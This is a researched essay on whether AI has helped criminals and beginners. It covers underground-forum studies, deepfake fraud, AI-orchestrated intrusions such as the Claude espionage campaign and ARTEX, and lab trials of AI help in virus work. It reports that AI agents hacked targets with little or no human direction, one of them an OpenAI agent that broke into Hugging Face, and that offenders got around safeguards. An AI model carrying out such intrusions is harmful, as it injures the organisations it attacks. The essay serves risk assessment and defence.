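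Different groups now specialise in different parts of a crime. One breaks into computers and sells access, another rents out networks of infected machines, and poorly paid workers with almost no technical skill do much of the routine work. A customer can pay a service to knock a website offline.

The need for skill had therefore already fallen considerably before AI models could write code. This makes AI's uplift, the extra ability it gives a user, easy to overestimate. A beginner who gets a working tool from a chatbot gains little if the same tool was already available free on a forum.

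### What forecasters expected from AI

In 2018, 26 researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and other organisations published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They considered technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. They mainly argued that attacks take skilled labour, so software that does this labour should let more people attack, more often and against more victims. They also expected attacks to become more effective, better targeted and harder to trace. The particular attacks the report described were hypothetical, including one in which a cleaning robot with a hidden bomb recognises a finance minister's face and explodes.

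Two years later Caldwell and colleagues, at University College London, published *AI-enabled future crime*. People from universities, the police, government and business had ranked about twenty crimes that might occur over the next fifteen years. They considered how much each would harm victims, how much criminals would profit, how achievable it was and how hard it would be to stop. Fake audio and video of real people came top. The most worrying group also included driverless vehicles used as weapons and tailored phishing, in which criminals use personal details to trick someone into giving away money or passwords. Robots that burgle houses came near the bottom. The ranking has no Brier score because it contains no probabilities.

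The fear of cloned voices came true quickly. In 2019 an insurer reported that a British energy company had lost about €220,000 after a phone call from someone who sounded like its parent company's chief executive. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of reported attacks in which criminals or spies used AI, includes a fake video call to the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong in January 2024. An employee who thought he was talking to senior colleagues sent the criminals about $25 million.

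The forecasts were weak on sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images or videos made with AI. The 2018 report and the London ranking concentrated on fraud, physical attacks and politics, but in 2019 the company Deeptrace reported that about 96 per cent of the deepfake videos it found online were pornographic. Hughes and colleagues found a forum seller who in 2023 was charging $1 for a fake nude picture of any woman the customer chose. In early 2026 people no longer needed a specialist seller, and used Grok, the AI model built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. The outcry included calls to ban the site.

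Deepfakes have also appeared in elections. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. People still argue about a fake recording that circulated days before Slovakia's 2023 election. But nobody has shown that a deepfake changed the result of a national election, and that would be hard to prove even if it had happened.

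| Forecast | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2018: criminals impersonate people with cloned voices | Arrived on time | Companies and families have lost money this way since about 2019 |
| 2018: fake recordings serve political manipulation | Arrived on time | They have appeared in many elections, with no proven effect on a national result |
| A looser forecast: deepfakes ruin the reputations of public figures | Arrived in another form | Many of the victims are private citizens, in sexual images |
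| 2020: terrorists use driverless vehicles as weapons | Not due until 2035 | No such attack is known so far |

### What offenders told each other

The best evidence on ordinary offenders comes from their own conversations. Hughes and colleagues searched more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, going back over 15 years, for words connected with AI. They kept the 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025. Software sorted these by topic. Two researchers then read 3,203 closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 others.

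They also tried using an AI model to pick out relevant discussions. About 80 per cent of its selections were relevant, but it almost always put them in the wrong detailed category. Most were long conversations about writing code with AI, which made up a small part of forum activity. Relying on the model alone would have greatly exaggerated how much AI was changing hacking.

The researchers found that AI gave beginners little help. Sellers advertised "dark AI", chatbots supposedly built for crime, and many people asked for free access, but hardly anyone described doing anything useful with them. The apparent developers of one such product admitted it was just an unrestricted chatbot. Beginners generally did better with ready-made scripts than with AI. Experienced members told beginners they had to understand code well enough to see which part the AI had got wrong. For people who could already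 program, AI saved time they would have spent looking up errors.

AI had made much more difference to bots and fraud. Some members earned money by filling websites with text, pushing the sites up Google's rankings and selling advertising. Each page earned very little, so they needed huge numbers of pages, which AI is good at producing. Others used AI to run fake social media accounts, or to write messages and make pictures for romance scams. Even these schemes took a lot of human work, and many made only a few hundred dollars a week. Each person earned less as more people joined in. Some romance scammers complained that lonely people were now talking to chatbots instead of them.

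Beginners also learn from other people on forums, which they join for company and status as well as instructions. A chatbot can't give them a reputation among hackers. Forum members disliked it when others posted AI-written advice, and some thought relying on AI was cheating. A purely technical forecast would miss this social obstacle, although it matters only to people who want to be hackers. Someone who just wants money, or revenge on an employer, may not care what forum members think.

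The researchers also read 575 discussions from a later sample, which extends to 10 July 2026. From January 2026, forum members widely adopted Anthropic's model Claude for programming. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it, and others finished a project but found that nobody would pay for it. The safeguards built into AI models also seemed to be working fairly well, because ways around them were hard to find and soon stopped working. The researchers advised governments and companies not to panic.

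These forums are open to anyone, so the study provides little evidence about private criminal groups or government hackers. People with a profitable method also have a reason to keep quiet about it. The researchers answer that a real breakthrough would have produced a trade in tools and guides, as earlier ones did, and they found hardly any. This argument works well for anything that had been around for a year, but it is weak for a tool released in the last weeks the data covers.

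Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, looked for an effect of generative AI on the number of reported attacks. They used 464 million reports of malicious internet addresses and about 281,000 reports of cryptocurrency scams, from roughly a year before ChatGPT's release to a year after. They fitted a trend to the earlier reports and tested whether its level or slope changed at the release. According to Hughes and colleagues, both kinds of report increased. But the increase may have had other causes. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT appeared, and a website that collects scam reports will receive more of them as it becomes better known.

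### Intrusions that AI carried out

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), about hackers who had used Claude to break into other organisations' computers. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the hackers worked for the Chinese state. Qasim (2025) notes in *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* that the hackers got into only a few of the targets.

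If a group is limited by human time, handing 80 per cent of the work to AI lets the same people run five times as many operations (1 / 0.2). Handing over 90 per cent lets them run ten times as many, and 99 per cent a hundred times as many, so the last few per cent matter most. But this only increases the number of operations run by people who already knew what they were doing. Hughes and colleagues were sceptical even of that increase, and cited a critic who thought the failure rate was high. They also warned that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend.

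Much stronger evidence of change has appeared since their data ended. In July 2026 somebody released ARTEX, a free AI tool for testing an organisation's defences, and attackers adopted it within weeks. The user sets a goal, and the software plans the steps, carries them out and adjusts to the results. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that on 5 December the FBI warned that attackers were using such tools in campaigns against governments, police forces and critical infrastructure worldwide. The FBI did not say how many incidents there had been. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to "numerous" incidents in the United States, but did not distinguish successful attacks from attempts.

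The FBI described a broader shift towards largely automated attacks. According to CISA, the tools let attackers work faster and against more organisations at once, but the methods and the weaknesses they exploit are familiar. People still direct the campaigns. In October, a group that the security company CrowdStrike believes is based in China targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malicious software at nine. Microsoft described another Chinese group that, in several cases, took under three hours to go from choosing a target to having powerful access to the target's cloud systems.

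*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes an attack that Google's analysts believe was the first with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion. The targets seem to have been French media, entertainment and education websites. The analysts thought it "highly likely" that others would use such systems, partly because of the low barrier to entry. They also noticed that the software worked quickly but left plenty of traces for investigators.

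Other governments are seeing similar attacks:

- Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure.
- India's cybersecurity agency warned of AI-assisted attacks that triggered unauthorised payments, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

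The Swiss figure of four successes out of five and CrowdStrike's nine out of 200 measure different things. CrowdStrike counted everyone the attackers targeted. The Swiss count includes only attacks that somebody noticed and investigated closely enough to identify the use of AI, and successful attacks are more likely to get that attention.

The totals in *AI Hacking Incidents* have risen steeply:

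| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did part or all of the work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

These are published reports, so some of the rise must come from investigators looking harder for AI. Only 57 of the 289 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers. The list also labels 25 attacks as run by AI on its own, whereas Google believes the one it reported in November was the first, so they evidently use different definitions. Still, better reporting can't easily explain why the share of cases in which AI did the work itself rose from 16 per cent in 2025 to 45 per cent in 2026.

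As another sign of change, Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days (flaws that attackers exploited before the software's maker knew of them) in August 2026, up from a monthly average of 11 earlier in the year and eight in 2025. But this is only one month, and the attacks didn't necessarily involve AI. Automation also produces a lot of rubbish. After the makers of one widely used piece of software fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed tools for exploiting them appeared within days, and most didn't work.

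The 2018 expectation that AI would take over much of the labour of hacking therefore rates as "arrived late". Almost none of this had happened by early 2023, when the five-year period ended.

There is less evidence that people without skills have gained an expert's abilities. Established groups ran the Chinese campaigns, and whoever built the system that Google found was clearly competent. *AI Hacking Incidents* includes some apparent beginners, such as teenagers in Japan who used an AI-written program against the mobile company Rakuten, but it grades the evidence for AI's role in that case as only "suspected". A better example is a man who sold ransomware in 2025 and who, according to Anthropic, seemed unable to build it without Claude's help. His customers, however, were buying a ready-made tool, as they could have done ten years earlier.

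### Beginners in the laboratory

Biology is a harder test of whether AI can replace skill, because the work is physical. AI models already do very well in written tests. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, a researcher recalled that in early 2025 an OpenAI model outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on questions about problems in their own specialities. He then helped to test whether such a model would be useful to a beginner doing laboratory work.

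*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use the best AI models of the time, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Over eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks, three of which formed the core of a procedure for making a virus. Their only training was in safety and, before they were divided, in how to use AI.

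Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without it reached the step. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

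The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to rule out a sizeable effect. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI may have slightly lowered a beginner's chances or more than doubled them.

Smaller trials are even less informative. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States divided ten employees with no laboratory experience into two groups. If each group had five people, and four succeeded with AI but only one without it, luck alone would still produce a result at least that favourable to AI about one time in ten.

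The Active Site trial is unusual because people forecast its result beforehand. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) how many beginners would complete the core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
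| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts. They overestimated the beginners even without AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is to learn. The forecasters' clearest mistake was about how often beginners succeed at all. They were closer on the effect of AI, since their medians imply that it would multiply the success rate by about 2.25 (27 / 12), which is within the trial's range of uncertainty.

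The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent before they learned the trial's result and 0.2 per cent afterwards. If a later trial found that AI made beginners five times as successful, they would raise it to 0.7 per cent. They evidently think that beginners face major obstacles besides a lack of laboratory skill.

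In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the trial's transcripts and notebooks and found that much of the written advice participants received was wrong. Their failures are therefore weaker evidence that tacit knowledge protects us than they would be if the advice had been excellent. On one of the core tasks, the original analysis suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen the right materials and only 12 of them succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main barrier. In their final attempt, only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was up to 41 per cent (12 / 29) rather than 21 per cent (12 / 56).

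The 29 were probably more capable than the rest, so the others might not have done as well with the same plan. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants. The trial is therefore good evidence about mid-2025 models but much weaker evidence about those of December 2026.

AI helps beginners far more when the whole task is on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. Those with AI also outperformed experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they ask better questions and can judge the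 answers. If so, a trial of complete beginners could miss the people AI helps most.

### When the software does the work itself

In Zhang's study, the AI models also often scored higher on their own than the beginners who were using them. The beginners made the results worse by asking the wrong question or ignoring a correct answer.

Most of the obstacles that Hughes and colleagues found for beginners were of this kind. Forum members had to know what to ask for, notice mistakes in the code and work out how to fix them. An agent that runs its own code, reads the error and tries again does much of this without the user's help. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the software platform Hugging Face without a skilled criminal to guide it, though Otto notes that it didn't seem to be after specific targets. Although the forum study is good evidence of what beginners did with chatbots, it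 is therefore a poor guide to what they will be able to do with agents.

Unreliable software is also less of an obstacle when attackers can easily try again. In the campaign against more than 200 organisations, the attackers planted malicious software at fewer than one in 20. At a success rate of 4.5 per cent, someone who can attack only five organisations has about a 20 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.955^5), while someone whose software attacks 200 can expect nine. A militia with a supply of drones has the same advantage over a lone attacker with one.

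Laboratory work doesn't offer this advantage, because each attempt takes days or weeks, uses up materials and needs somebody in the room. An agent can improve the plan, and Rodriguez and colleagues show that planning was a bigger problem than it seemed. But the agent can't do the bench work unless the user has automated equipment or pays a company. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7 per cent of beginners with AI to complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11 per cent in 2030. A result of 20 per cent or more in the next trial would mean that bench work is ceasing to be an obstacle much faster than they expected.

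Offenders also face obstacles unrelated to skill. A thief has to find a buyer for stolen data, and an extortionist needs a victim who will pay, and fewer victims now do. If agents let ten times as many people attempt the same crime, they will compete for the same victims, as the romance scammers already do. Automation may therefore increase the damage much more than it increases anyone's income. Low income would discourage people who want money, but not people who only want to cause damage.

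AI companies can watch for misuse and close accounts, as Anthropic did with the espionage campaign, but they can't do this once a tool is free to copy. GitHub removed ARTEX on 8 October 2026. The Hacker News reports that researchers had found 8,427 ARTEX control panels online by late November, and that 90 per cent of them first appeared after the removal. Some belong to people using the tool as intended, to test their own defences.

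For terrorism, the main question is still whether anyone wants to attack by hacking. Glazzard and colleagues, who doubt that AI will transform terrorism, expect more harm from hostile states and organised criminals, and the cases of 2026 support them so far. But terrorists came to prefer bombs when serious hacking took years to learn. If people become able to learn it in an afternoon, a group might try it alongside its usual methods.
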